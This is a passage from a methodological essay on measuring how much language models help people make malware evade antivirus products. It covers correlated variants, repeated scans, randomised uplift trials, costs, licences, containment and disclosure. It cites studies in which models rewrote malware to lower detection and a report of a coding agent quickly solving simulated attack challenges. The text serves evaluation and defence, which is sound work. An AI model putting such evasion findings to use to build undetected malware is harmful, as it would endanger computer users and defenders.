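These calculations treat every original as an independent test, which is reasonable for 80 unrelated programs but not for many variants of a few programs. If an engine detects a distinctive part of one program, it may catch nearly all of that program's variants. If the model removes that part, nearly all of them may go undetected.

A version of the formula for VirusTotal's correlated engines gives the number of independent tests that a set of related variants is worth:

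*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of variants, *m* is the average number of variants per program, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same program. When *ρ* is 0, those results are no more alike than the results for unrelated programs, and when it is 1, they are always the same.

*LLMalMorph* made 618 variants of ten programs, or 61.8 per program. If the correlation is 0.5, the variants carry as much information as

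618 ÷ (1 + 60.8 × 0.5) = 618 ÷ 31.4 ≈ 20

independent tests. The 0.5 is an assumption. A correlation of 0.1 would give about 87 tests, and a correlation of 1 would give ten, one for each program.

In that study, 72.7 percent of the variants had a lower detection ratio than their originals. The margin of sampling error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way with 618 independent tests, but about 20 points with only 20 tests.

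Making ten times as many variants of the same ten programs would hardly help, raising the total only from 19.7 to just under 20 independent tests. A single variant of each of 50 unrelated programs would count as 50. AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2009), which sets out both sides of several disputes, includes the similar objection that a tester who turns 1,000 samples into 10,000 by disguising each in ten ways really has only the original 1,000.

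Rossow and colleagues recommend balancing a collection across malware families, because a family that constantly changes its files can otherwise dominate the results. Researchers should also report results for each family separately, because an average for one mix of families may not hold for another. In *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues found that engines detected some families much more often than others, and that malware collected in Brazil was harder to detect than a worldwide collection.

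### Later scans and failed attempts

An evasion rate from the first day can't show how long the advantage lasts. Botacin and colleagues rescanned newly discovered files every day for 30 days. Detection changed considerably over that time, and every engine stopped detecting some files it had previously caught. Researchers could scan on fixed dates, such as the first day, a week later and a month later, and report all the results.

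Repeated scans can raise detection rates because a vendor may learn from the test files. To measure this effect, researchers could hold back a random half of the samples until the last scan date. If the product then detects a larger share of the previously scanned files than of the held-back ones, the earlier scans probably caused part of the improvement.

A rigorous evaluation should account for every attempt, including those in which the model refused, produced nothing, or wrote a program that didn't work. If researchers report only nine finished samples, readers can't tell whether the model made ten attempts or a thousand.

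Researchers can guard against selective reporting by publishing their plan before the test. Commercial testers already have a framework for this in AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), which sets out how testers and vendors should behave. The test plan in SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) follows a later version of the standard. SecureIQLab states that it alone is responsible for the plan's content, so following the standard doesn't mean that AMTSO endorses the design.

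In September 2026, according to its *Documents* page, AMTSO adopted guidelines for testing security products for AI agents and extended its sandbox evaluation framework to cover language models as samples. Both concern tests of defences, so researchers who want to measure a model's contribution still have to add a baseline and a limit on attempts.

### A randomised trial of uplift

To show that a model helps people, researchers need to test people. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign participants to a group with the model or a control group without it. Differences in skill and motivation then tend to even out between the groups, so a large gap in the results probably comes from the model. If participants chose their own group, the keenest programmers might all choose the model.

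*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that provides a useful template. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. One group could then use both language models and the internet, while the control group could use only the internet, with language models blocked on participants' laptops and on the network. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

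Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate to a quarter to raising it 2.6-fold, so they don't show that the models were useless. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6 to 12 percent.

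An evasion trial could run into the same problem if few beginners produce a working, undetected file. Researchers should therefore also record intermediate steps, such as whether the participant's program runs. In the biology trial, the share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the group with models for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The main outcome alone would not have shown this.

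Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. On that basis, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. With those 25 people excluded, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant. The researchers reported both results, but a less careful team could have published only the significant one.

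The choice of task also affects how much uplift a trial finds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on computer-based biology problems instead of laboratory work, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. A malware trial that asked for written answers might also find a large uplift, even if few participants could turn their answers into a working program.

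*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 157 people, run for the research organization RAND on behalf of AISI. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, and the uplift from AI access was mostly too small or uncertain to be statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical experience. This difference is one reason to recruit enough people at each skill level to analyse the groups separately.

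Half of the participants with AI had at least some requests refused. But Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters, so the two trials measured the effects of different kinds of access.

Trials can go out of date quickly. RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running newer models. Claude Code solved each one in less than an hour, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total. The trial's results may have been right about the chatbots of 2025, but they were a poor guide to current AI by the time RAND published them in May 2026.

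Human trials can't easily keep up with new models. Even a small trial can take months to plan and run, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and describe standard task libraries and versioned test systems as emerging solutions. With these, a team could repeat the same tasks whenever a new model appears. Testing agents alone first would also save time. If an agent nearly always succeeds, a shorter human trial could test whether beginners can set it up and recognize when it has failed.

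For malware evasion, the main outcome could be whether a participant makes at least one working file that a complete, held-out product neither blocks nor reports. Both groups would get the same hours, the same ordinary tools, and the same number of tests against a practice product.

Such a trial could teach beginners to make malware. To reduce this risk, researchers could use stand-in programs whose harmful action works only on the test computers. Antivirus products may treat stand-ins differently from real malware, so professionals would need to test a few real samples as a check.

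### Cost and licences

A full evaluation would be expensive, probably more because of staff time than computing. Suppose researchers test 400 malicious and 100 harmless programs, each in its original form, altered by a tool and altered by a model. Testing these 1,500 files against five antivirus products on three dates would take 22,500 runs. At ten minutes per run, 20 virtual machines would finish in about eight days. Checking that the 1,200 malicious files work, at 15 minutes each, would take one person 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work. Most of these numbers are guesses.

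The team could save time by checking only the originals and the variants that escaped detection. If it still had to cut something, it should first test fewer variants per program, since those after the first few add little information. Dropping the baseline or the harmless files would save less and make the result much harder to interpret. Tests with a live security team cost far more. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including active defenders in evaluations but warn that the results then depend on the defenders' skill.

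Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results without the vendor's consent, and AI companies' terms commonly prohibit using their models to make malware. Researchers may therefore need written permission from both the vendor and the AI company. They should get it before the test, and it should allow publication whatever the outcome. If vendors could withdraw consent after seeing the results, published studies would tend to be those in which their products did well.

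### Testing and publishing safely

In its principles, AMTSO forbids creating new malware for tests but accepts that testers may have legitimate reasons to alter existing samples. Studies in which a model writes new malware therefore conflict with the rule, but studies in which a model rewrites known malware may be acceptable.

In AMTSO's 2009 debate, opponents of creating samples argue that testers can find plenty of fresh malware in circulation. Circulating malware is suitable for testing a product but not for measuring a model's success rate, because the model's failed attempts seldom reach a malware collection and nobody can be sure which tools the attacker used. In *Sample creation not considered harmful*, Medeiros Nunes de Castro and Aycock (2013) object that testing standards are biased towards existing malware and give little guidance on new kinds of platform and defence, and they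 argue that researchers can extend testing safely. Supporters of sample creation in AMTSO's debate add that testers should ensure any new sample's harmful function can't operate outside the laboratory.

Isolating the test machines is difficult because a complete antivirus product may need the internet to reach its vendor. Cutting the connection would weaken the product and raise the evasion rate, but leaving it open could let the malware spread or attack strangers. Researchers could allow traffic only to the vendor's service and run an imitation of the malware's server inside the laboratory. Before testing, they should also agree with the vendor, without revealing the samples, on how it will handle any its product uploads.

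Rossow and colleagues reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 whose experiments involved running malware, and 71 percent described no safety precautions. Some teams may have taken precautions without mentioning them, but reviewers could not tell. A rigorous report would describe how the team contained the malware and whether anything got out.

Researchers can publish the design, dates, counts at every stage and results by malware family without releasing samples, prompts, code or a description of which changes worked best. This gives attackers less help, but it also prevents most outsiders from repeating the experiment. As a compromise, Pierazzi and colleagues shared their code and data with other researchers through a private repository. Reviewers could also visit the laboratory, or connect to it securely, and rerun a random selection of files without taking copies.

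Vendors need more detail than the public because they have to fix the weaknesses. AMTSO encourages testers to report missed malware to vendors promptly, but sharing the samples before the last scheduled scan would spoil the later results. Waiting a few weeks probably does little harm if the samples have never left the laboratory. But if attackers are already using the same method, the team should tell the vendors at once and end the repeat scans early.
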